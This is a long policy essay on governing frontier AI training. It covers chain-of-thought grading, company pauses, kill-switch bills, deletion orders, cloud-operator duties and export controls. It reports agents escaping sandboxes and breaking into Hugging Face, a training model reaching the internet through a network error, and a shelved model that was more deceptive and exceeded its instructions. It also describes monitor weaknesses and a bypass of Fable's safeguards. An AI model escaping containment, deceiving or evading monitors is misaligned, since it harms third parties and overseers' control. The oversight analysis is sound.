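OpenAI accidentally broke this rule by giving graders access to the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. It investigated and published evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis. Redwood is a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, and its reviewer drew on discussions with OpenAI staff.

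An outsider counting FLOP could not have found this mistake, because having a grader read the reasoning adds too little computation to notice in the total.

With the reward code and logs, an inspector could quickly determine whether the grader read the model's chain of thought, without repeating the training. The inspector could search the grader's saved inputs for passages of reasoning, or take an old answer, swap in a different chain of thought and run the grader again. If the score consistently changes, the grader was reading the chain of thought when it shouldn't have. A grader that is itself a language model may give slightly different scores each time, so the inspector would need to repeat the test more than once.

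### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence on whether a developer can stop a run comes from developers themselves. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI halted several kinds of work over the following weeks, and Anthropic halted some of its own.

| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | What followed |
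|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reported 20 July | Internal use of a model built for long tasks | Not published | Limited access, with new tests and monitoring |
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | Varied by project | Projects resumed one by one |
| OpenAI, reported 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
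| Anthropic, reported 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks for the environments | No outside confirmation |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access |

The July halt on the model for long tasks was caused by failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees saw the failures only once they were using the model. A safety case written before then would have relied on those incomplete tests, which is a reason to update the case during development.

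In August, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the company had paused some frontier AI training because its models were improving quickly, and that it had committed to step in when capabilities outpaced safety work. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that he also called for common industry-wide standards. OpenAI alone decided what to stop and what to resume.

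The September halt began when a model in training exploited a network configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the July incident through its new monitors, they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That result is encouraging, but OpenAI knew about the incident when it improved the monitors, so the replay is a weaker test than a new attack would be.

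During the 11 days, OpenAI moved training offline and had teams of agents try to escape. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired these flaws and found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though this wording doesn't rule out a more difficult route.

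Outsiders have confirmed little of this. OpenAI published details of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. According to Mother Jones, the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records.

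OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond its instructions. The company still has the model, and thezvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI hopes to continue training from the same base model.

Anthropic has since delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it says had nothing to do with any safety incident. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports this, citing the news site TechCrunch. A delay like this is especially hard to confirm because outsiders don't know when the run would otherwise have started. The chips can also serve customers in the meantime, so the data centre's power use may not fall.

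These pauses still weaken the claim that stopping a frontier run is impractical. OpenAI has built a central control that can halt a research project's model output within 35 seconds of a stop command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. This would interrupt reinforcement learning, because the model learns from answers it generates. Pre-training doesn't need such output, so stopping it would take a different control. A regulator could order a developer to use either control, but would need people or trusted records inside the company to check that training had not resumed.

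### A common trigger for showing safeguards

OpenAI has complained that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage when it did not know whether other developers followed comparable standards. Its proposal for common limits, which InfoCom described on 1 December, would require companies to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed an agreed level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

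OpenAI suggests measuring the level partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. It comes directly from the pre-training loss L:

perplexity = eᴸ

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Unlike a FLOP count, perplexity improves when a developer finds better data or a better architecture, so using it would correct some of the drift in compute thresholds.

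Average loss per token and perplexity both depend on how a developer splits text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same total probability to a passage, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 500 tokens, its average loss is 2.0 and its perplexity about 7.4. If the other uses 400 longer tokens, the figures are 2.5 and 12.2, although both predicted the passage equally well. A regulator would have to test every model on the same text and measure loss per character or byte.

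OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Run A and Run B would have had the same perplexity before reinforcement learning began. OpenAI's published scores also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Regulators could use perplexity to help decide when a developer must provide a safety case, but only alongside other tests.

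### Orders to stop

The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give the US government legal power to order shutdowns. Its sponsors are Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, and the official House record dates its introduction to 23 July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack. Supporters quoted by Lieu's office argue that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems when those systems malfunction.

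The U.S. House text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering others an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop the system's inference, cut off users and shut it down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

If an incident occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating records, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check compliance through audits, records or an on-site inspection. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.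 Fines for disobeying an order could reach $20 million a day.

The bill never mentions stopping a training run, although SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown did. An order under the new bill could still interrupt reinforcement learning by stopping the inference it relies on. The Secretary might also argue that a halt to training is a proportionate response, since the listed actions are only examples. A developer could reply that a model still in training has not yet been "developed" with $100 million of computing power. The bill would not apply to a laboratory with no large income from its AI system.

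The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, so OpenAI could have claimed this exemption. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The September escape happened during training, so it fits the bill's definition of lost control more easily. Legislators could remove the doubt by exempting only tests that stay contained.

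A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also create an emergency power to shut systems down. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, warned that the Hugging Face attack could be the first of several escalating accidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The bill would permanently override state rules and make a new under secretary of commerce responsible for enforcement. thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, objects that if this official didn't want to enforce the law, nobody else could.

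### Orders to delete

A regulator can order a developer to destroy what a finished training run produced. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has given such orders to companies that obtained training data unlawfully.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that it misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, kept photos after users closed their accounts, and used customers' pictures to develop face-recognition technology. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete the photos of users who had left, the numerical descriptions it had made of faces without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about an app that collected children's data without proper parental consent. It paid $1.5 million and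 had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them.

Both orders covered models built "in whole or in part" with the data. If the orders had covered only the data, a company could have deleted the original files and still benefited from breaking the law. But both cases were settled, so no court had to decide how far the remedy can go. Neither company had trained a frontier model. If a few thousand unlawful documents ended up among trillions of training tokens, the same wording would require the developer to delete the whole model. Repeating Meta's final run for Llama 3.1 405B would take about 26 million chip-hours, or $53 million at $2 per chip-hour.

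A narrower order would often be enough for a fault in a late training stage. The developer of Run B could delete every version of the model trained with the unguarded reward, return to the pre-trained checkpoint and repeat the reinforcement learning with a better reward. At the speed Meta achieved, this stage would take about six days on the full cluster and cost around $4.4 million. Generating text is usually less efficient than training, so the stage would actually take longer and cost more, but still far less than starting again.

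The regulator would also have to find any models derived from Run B's model, which might have written their training data or graded their answers. IT之家 reports that OpenAI asks developers in its guidelines to keep track of such uses, so that they can remove the effects of a misaligned model's output. Without these records, an order to delete everything derived from a model would be almost impossible to check.

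Deletion can't recover weights that a developer has released. Liberal.gr's *Νέα αναβολή για το μοντέλο GPT-5 με εντολή Άλτμαν* reports that Altman gave the irreversibility of release as a reason for delaying OpenAI's open model in 2025. After a deletion, the engineers also still know which data mixture worked and which experiments failed, so they can build a replacement faster than the original.

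Deleting a model too early can also destroy evidence. Investigators may need the weights to learn what the model can do, and the checkpoints to find out when its behaviour changed. A regulator should therefore require the developer to preserve everything, as the AI Kill Switch Act would, and order deletion only after the investigation.

### Fixed methods or required results

The main objection to rules about training methods is that they may lock poor practice into law. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that premature regulation could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but that mature research could take decades. He prefers early, rough commitments that companies keep revising. He suggests that critics judge companies less on the rigour of their first version than on how often they revise it and whether they resolve the questions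 they left open.

OpenAI's recent history supports him. In August, staff had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before a pause was expected. By late September, the company's guidelines called for runs to pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, and by November it had the 35-second stop control. A law that copied the August procedure would have been out of date within weeks. The law wouldn't have prevented OpenAI from doing better, but a slower company could have cited it as proof that 30 minutes was enough.

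The usual alternative is to specify results. A law could require that a model tamper with its tests less than once in 100,000 tasks, and let the developer decide how to achieve this. Such a rule can still apply when training methods change, but proving compliance takes a lot of testing. If a model passes n independent tests in a row, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so the developer would need about 300,000 passes in a row. Even these would be weak evidence if the model behaved better because it recognised the tests.

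A rule that requires a vague result is worse, because a developer can only guess at what an official will consider safe. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House adviser, describes the federal limits on releasing Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026. It argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval, and that officials would therefore keep refusing. A developer can follow a rule about graders, by contrast, on the day it takes effect.

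Chain-of-thought grading is the hardest case for those who would regulate only results. The result that matters is whether monitors can detect a model's bad intentions. If training has taught the model to conceal them, it may pass a test based on its reasoning. Inspectors can still check whether the grader's inputs included the chain of thought, so here a rule about the method is more reliable than a test of the outcome.

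That rule could become useless too, if developers move to models that do most of their reasoning without writing it down. A legislature could guard against this by giving each method rule an expiry date and letting a developer use another method if its safety case shows that method protects monitoring at least as well. Someone outside the company would have to judge the safety case, or developers could use the exception to avoid the rule whenever it became expensive.

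## Duties on cloud and data-centre operators

Many developers rent their chips, so the company they rent from already knows when a large training run starts, roughly how big it is and when it stops. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments regulate AI developers partly through these cloud and data-centre operators, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Few operators have clusters big enough for frontier training, and one operator often serves several AI companies, so a regulator would deal with only a handful of firms.

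Operators would have to secure the developer's weights, data and unpublished methods against theft, and keep records of who used which chips and for how long. They would also have to verify some of what customers declare, and enforce rules by refusing or cutting off computing power.

Operators already keep most of the relevant records for billing and maintenance. They also guard their buildings and isolate customers from one another. Heim and colleagues think these measures protect careful customers against opportunistic thieves, but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers. Cutting off a customer is technically simple, but verification is harder because an operator can confirm only what it can see.

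### Checking who the customer is

Records are of little use if nobody knows whom they describe, so the scheme starts with customer identification, which banks call "know your customer". The most detailed American version is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. It sets out these steps:

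1. The provider asks each prospective customer for a name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses it will use.
2. If the customer is an organisation, the provider identifies its "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who owns or controls at least 25% of it or has substantial control over it.
3. The provider works out whether the customer or any owner is foreign. If they are all American, it doesn't have to verify their identities.
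4. It verifies the identity of foreign customers and owners, with documents or by other means, until it has a reasonable belief about who they are.
5. If it can't do so, it follows a written procedure for refusing, monitoring or closing the account.
6. It keeps the records for two years after the account closes or was last used, and certifies its procedures to the Commerce Department every year.

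Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have to make the same checks. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

A determined customer could still hide behind a shell company. If five owners hold 20% each, none of them counts as a beneficial owner under the 25% test, so the provider would have to find out who really controls the company. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on them. That would be far too expensive for every cloud account, but very few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

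### What the proposed rule would report about training

The same proposal would have required providers to report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, within 15 days of learning about the deal. The Commerce Department would have defined such models by technical conditions, possibly including a compute threshold. Knowing about a deal included being aware that it was highly probable, so a provider couldn't have escaped the duty by refusing to look at the facts.

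The report would name the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the security measures protecting the weights. It would also include "information on training practices", but the only example in the text is garbled and appears to mean the model of chip. The Department could ask for more if it saw a risk to national security. But to answer a question about the reward or the data mixture, a provider would usually have to ask its customer.

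Violations could bring a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could also lead to prison.

The i2Coalition, an industry group, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their models. Providers can know only so much about those models, but one that just forwards a certificate adds nothing to what the developer could have told the government itself. Heim and colleagues would also collect declarations, but would have the operator compare them with its own measurements.

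AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still lists the rule as a proposal, based on a copy from March 2025. By then, the rule had lost part of its legal basis because Executive Order 14110, the source of the training reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers, had been revoked. The identity checks were called for by Executive Order 13984 of January 2021. Export law has since given operators a separate reason to identify their customers, because the November 2026 rule on remote access depends on who rents the chips, regardless of how they train models.

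### What an operator can learn from the bill

Suppose a customer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about the speed Meta achieved with its H100s. Thirty days is 2.592 × 10⁶ seconds, so the customer needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.592 × 10⁶) ≈ 96,000 chips

Each chip runs for 720 hours, for a total of about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $139 million. Heim and colleagues give a different example for the same threshold, 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. That chip count looks too high, since the same arithmetic gives just under 40,000, but no operator could overlook a customer of either size.

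The chip-hours billed to a customer set an upper limit on the computation in any one training run. A customer could use 69 million chip-hours for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten runs of 10²⁵, or a month of answering questions from the public. If the customer declares ten separate runs, the operator can check the claim against network traffic. Ten groups of 9,600 chips would exchange a great deal of data within each group and little between groups, whereas a single run would exchange data across all the groups.

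A customer might also split one training run between operators. If it used 96,000 chips for ten days at each of three operators in turn, each operator would bill only 23 million chip-hours and count about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But each would see 96,000 chips working at once, so Heim and colleagues want operators to estimate the rate of computation as well as the total.

They also argue that splitting a training run across several operators to stay under a threshold is impractical. Each new generation of models has needed about ten times the computation of the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten operators to train the next generation. This argument holds only while the threshold stays close to the frontier and the developer wants a full generation's improvement. A developer that needed 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could stay below a threshold of 10²⁶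 by using two operators.

| Information | Does the operator have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably by making the work less efficient |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some operators do | Partly, at a similar cost |
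| Source code, training data, reward | Normally not | The operator has nothing to compare with a false claim |

Only the last row would separate Run A from Run B, which differed in their rewards.

### Telling training from inference

An operator can learn a little more by classifying the work on its chips as training or inference. During training, the chips usually run at a steady load, exchange data in regular patterns and update the model's weights at the end of each step. Inference does not change the weights, and its load varies with user demand.

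*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed how to reliably distinguish training, inference and non-AI work as an open research question. Heim and colleagues warned that researchers in earlier studies, including the one that reached 95% accuracy, had mostly run the workloads themselves, on few types of hardware. They warned that a commercial data centre would be much more varied.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tests the distinction between training and inference more directly. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the power draw of one Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computation with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The optimiser's update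 to the weights was especially easy to recognise. They made another 680 recordings to test four ways of disguising training as inference.

That experiment used one chip with a probe attached, while an inspector might have a single electricity meter for a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this harder case. The total load is

P(t) = P_main(t) + Σ P_tr(t) + Σ P_ft(t)

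where the terms are the power drawn by one dominant training run, by smaller training runs and by fine-tuning. For comparison, the model replaces the dominant run with inference that has the same share of peak power. The detector has to tell these two cases apart even though the smaller runs produce rhythms similar to the main one. Results from modelled loads still need checking at real sites, where other equipment and customers add noise.

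Operators can also detect training using telemetry, the status readings they collect from their chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a test set of 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as something else, along with 40 inference and 19 non-AI workloads. It contrasts its approach with a method that identified inference with 87–93% accuracy but added at least 1,200% overhead, which no paying customer would tolerate. It also cites a study that found systematic differences in power use between training and inference outside the laboratory, in Microsoft's cloud.

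Accuracy of 97% would still be too low to accuse customers automatically. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 large workloads, 20 of which are undeclared training runs, and the classifier is right 97% of the time both on those 20 and on the rest. It will find about 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 29 others. The operator should use the result to decide which customers to question, and report a customer only if their explanation doesn't fit the other records.

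Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference. In that stage of Run A and Run B, generating answers took 2 of every 8 FLOP, and a developer may do this on separate chips. A classifier would correctly label the work on those chips as inference, while the EU's AI Act would count it as training. Ansari warns that as training and inference become more alike, regulators may no longer be able to rely on the distinction.

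### Developers that own their data centres

The proposal depends on the operator being independent of the developer, and at several leading companies it isn't. Google and Meta run data centres for their own models, so they would be reporting on themselves. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, OpenAI had close financial ties with its operator, Microsoft, and Anthropic had them with Amazon. An operator that profits from a model's success has a reason to overlook a violation.

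Heim and colleagues would treat a company's own use of its chips like a customer's, so that it couldn't avoid the rules by claiming to have no customers. Such a company would still have no independent provider to report on it, so they also suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers, licences for operators and, in some cases, competition law to limit partnerships that encourage collusion. Under the Commerce proposal, which covered one kind of partnership, an American provider would have to report investing in a foreign company through computing credits if it had reason to believe the company would use them to train a covered model.

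A regulator could also seek information from suppliers that the developer doesn't own. Chip makers know how many processors they delivered, and an electricity company can measure the site's consumption. The regulator could use these figures to detect a false claim about the size of a cluster, but not to learn how the developer trained its model. For companies with their own data centres, duties on operators therefore can't replace access to the developer's files and staff.

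### Confidentiality and foreign providers

Operators normally promise not to look at customers' code and data unless the law compels them or a machine needs repair. Developers have good reason to insist on this because some operators, including Google, compete with them. Heim and colleagues call routine access to code and data unacceptable. They hope that protected areas inside chips will eventually let customers prove specific facts about a training run without revealing anything else.

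An operator that records power in enough detail to detect training might also collect clues to an algorithmic secret. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites research that recovered the layout of a neural network from the magnetic field around a chip's power cables. A rule should therefore limit how much detail operators record, how long they keep the readings and who may see them. In most cases, Heim and colleagues would have operators report only well-founded suspicions instead of sending every measurement to the government.

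Strict duties in one country may also drive customers to another. The Commerce proposal excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, so a customer might have avoided the checks by signing with one of them. But if the subsidiaries were included, foreign customers may not want an American company reporting on them to the US government. Heim and colleagues suggest that, among allies, the operator could report to the customer's own government, which would then share some information with the United States.

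### Whether an operator should stop a run

Operators can already suspend accounts, and often do when customers don't pay. Under the Commerce proposal, the government could have ordered providers to restrict foreign customers linked to malicious cyber activity. Under the preamble, such an order would take effect 30 days after publication, but the rule's text gave providers at least 180 days to comply. The customer in the 30-day example could have finished training by either date. The proposal also didn't let the government stop a training run merely because someone might later misuse the model.

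Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a worldwide "pause button" that could prevent any training run above a set limit. It would include chip registries, caps built into hardware, and identity checks on buyers of computing power. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms aren't ready and that governments may lack the will to adopt them.

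Refusing to start a run is easier to justify than interrupting one. A law could forbid operators to provide a cluster of a given size until the customer shows that it has notified the regulator. The operator would only have to check a document, and a mistake before training began would cost little. In the 30-day example, each day of interruption would leave $4.6 million of rented computing time idle. An operator that competes with its customer might also welcome an excuse to interrupt the run. A regulator should therefore normally decide whether to stop a run, under published rules and with a quick appeal, but an operator needs to be free to act at once if a model is attacking its systems.

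Cutting off a customer's access to chips may not end the training. A full checkpoint for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 4.9 terabytes. The customer could copy it over a 10-gigabit connection in little more than an hour and load it onto another operator's cluster to continue training. To be effective, an order would also have to require the operator to freeze the stored checkpoints and notify other operators.

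An operator could help preserve evidence about the training method without reading it. Before providing a large cluster, it could require the developer to submit cryptographic hashes of its training code, its reward and the order of its training data. A regulator that later obtained the files could check whether the developer had altered them, though it would have to repeat parts of the run to confirm that the developer had used them. A developer with its own data centre would have to submit the hashes to the regulator or another outsider.

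## Export controls and secrecy rules for algorithms

Export controls and secrecy rules are meant to keep technology away from people who might misuse it, such as foreign armies and spies. When applied to training, they limit who may learn a method but not how its owner uses it. They would therefore treat Run A and Run B, which differed only in their rewards, the same way.

### How export law treats an algorithm

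Governments keep lists of weapons and of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, and exporters need a licence to send many of these items abroad. About 40 states coordinate their lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) finds that many governments are unsure how these rules apply to AI. A model, or the algorithm and data behind it, can count as "software" or "technology".

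Software is controlled if a list names it or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology means specific information, such as formulae, blueprints or manuals, that is necessary to develop, produce or use a product. It is controlled only if it is "required" for a listed item, meaning that it is peculiarly responsible for, and not merely useful in, achieving the performance or functions that put the item on the list.

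Basic scientific research and information in the public domain are generally exempt. An unlisted item may still need a licence under "catch-all" controls, which apply to exports for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo.

Anyone may export the optimiser Muon, which DeepSeek adopted for its recent models, to any country because its inventors published it. Even if it were secret, it would probably need no licence, because basic learning algorithms have too many uses to count as "required" for one item on the control list.

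If an American developer emails its unpublished recipe for reinforcement learning to engineers in its London office, the email is an export, even within one company, and the public-domain exemption doesn't apply. But neither the American control list nor the Wassenaar list currently includes frontier language models, so the recipe can't count as technology "required" for a listed model. The developer can normally send it without a licence, unless a catch-all control applies.

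Suppose an arms contractor fine-tunes an open-weight vision model on labelled footage from missile cameras so that the model can pick out targets. The contractor has modified software for use in a listed weapon, so the adapted model needs a licence, although the original open model stays exempt. The labelled footage probably needs a licence too, since someone prepared it for that weapon.

A government can put an algorithm directly on its export control list. China added certain recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies in 2020, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. Frontier training methods would be much harder to list, because the entry would have to describe methods that their owners keep secret and replace within months.

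### Why these transfers are hard to detect

Customs officers can't inspect a training method that crosses a border in an email, a video call or an engineer's memory. SIPRI notes that authorities therefore depend on specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Some exporters don't realise that such transfers count as exports.

Model weights are easier to guard than training methods because they take up far more data. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes. If a developer capped outgoing traffic at one gigabyte a day for each account, a thief using one account would need more than two years to copy the weights out. A 50-kilobyte description of the training method would use only 1/20,000 of one day's limit.

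American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with this sort of theft in 2024. They alleged that he copied text from confidential files about the company's AI computing systems into a note-taking app, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He uploaded more than 500 files over about a year. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Those laws punish theft only after it has happened, and they work only if the company notices it.

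### A control on weights that nobody enforced

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security added model weights to its export rules for the first time. The AI Diffusion Rule created a control list entry, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models, with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. It excluded models whose weights were public.

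Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Before then, the Bureau's new head, Jeffrey Kessler, told officials not to enforce the rule, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But the entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips removed it, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

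Entry 4E091 covered the weights that training produces, not the training method. This made it fairly practical, since a developer knows which file holds the weights and how much computation produced them. But its compute threshold would have become outdated, as any other would.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. His letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for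 everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few cybersecurity partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence; Anthropic disables both models |
| 23 June | A customer with employees in Canada sues the government |
| 26 June | The Department exempts certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, for Mythos 5 only |
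| 30 June | The Department withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 worldwide |

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Bureau inform a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries. According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick wrote that such users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models. But he required a licence for every foreign person in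 the world, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, raised the same issue. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked Lutnick whether unrestricted models had similar abilities and whether the Department had tested all the models against one standard.

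They also asked whether the Department had followed the interagency and public notice process for identifying an emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one.

Lutnick withdrew the order after negotiations with Anthropic. In his withdrawal letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, he said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It offered the government earlier access to future models, and staff and computing power for testing.

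The episode showed that export law can stop the use of a frontier model within hours. It also gave officials enough leverage to win promises that no statute required. But the order covered only access to finished models. It didn't require Anthropic to change how it trained models or to stop training successors. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set by statute. The criticism is fair, because Anthropic had to guess the reason for the order.

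### Whether using a model is an export

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a person's questions through Fable counts as an export when that person never sees the weights or code. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States is a "deemed export" only if it amounts to a "release". The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in 2016 that merely potential access to technology isn't a release. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

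The Department's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could distil the model by training its own model on the answers, so access might gradually transfer the technology itself. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An expert can laboriously reconstruct parts of the source code from it, yet the rule on deemed exports does not cover object code. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) was more favourable to the government, calling its legal authority plausible, though he found the facts murky.

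Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the Bureau explicit power over remote access. Lawyers have taken the bill as a sign that the Bureau lacked the power, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had argued for it.

An unpublished training method would raise fewer of these doubts. If a developer emails the method to an engineer in London, the engineer receives the information itself, so the email is plainly a release. Section 744.22(b) covers any item subject to the regulations, which generally includes unpublished American technology even if it is not on any control list. The Bureau could therefore try to require a licence for the email by writing to the developer, as it did with Fable. It would still need to show the risk of diversion and to know that the method existed. Such an order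 could also bar foreign engineers in California from their own project. For a company with an international research team, that might slow training more than a limit on customers would.

### Secrecy orders and data "born secret"

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, while secrecy rules can stop its inventor from telling anyone about it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency finds that disclosure would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year and can be renewed, and about 6,000 were in force in the early 2020s. The inventor can claim compensation.

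This power has little use against a frontier developer because it depends on a patent application. Patents are public, so a company that wants to hide a training method keeps it as a trade secret.

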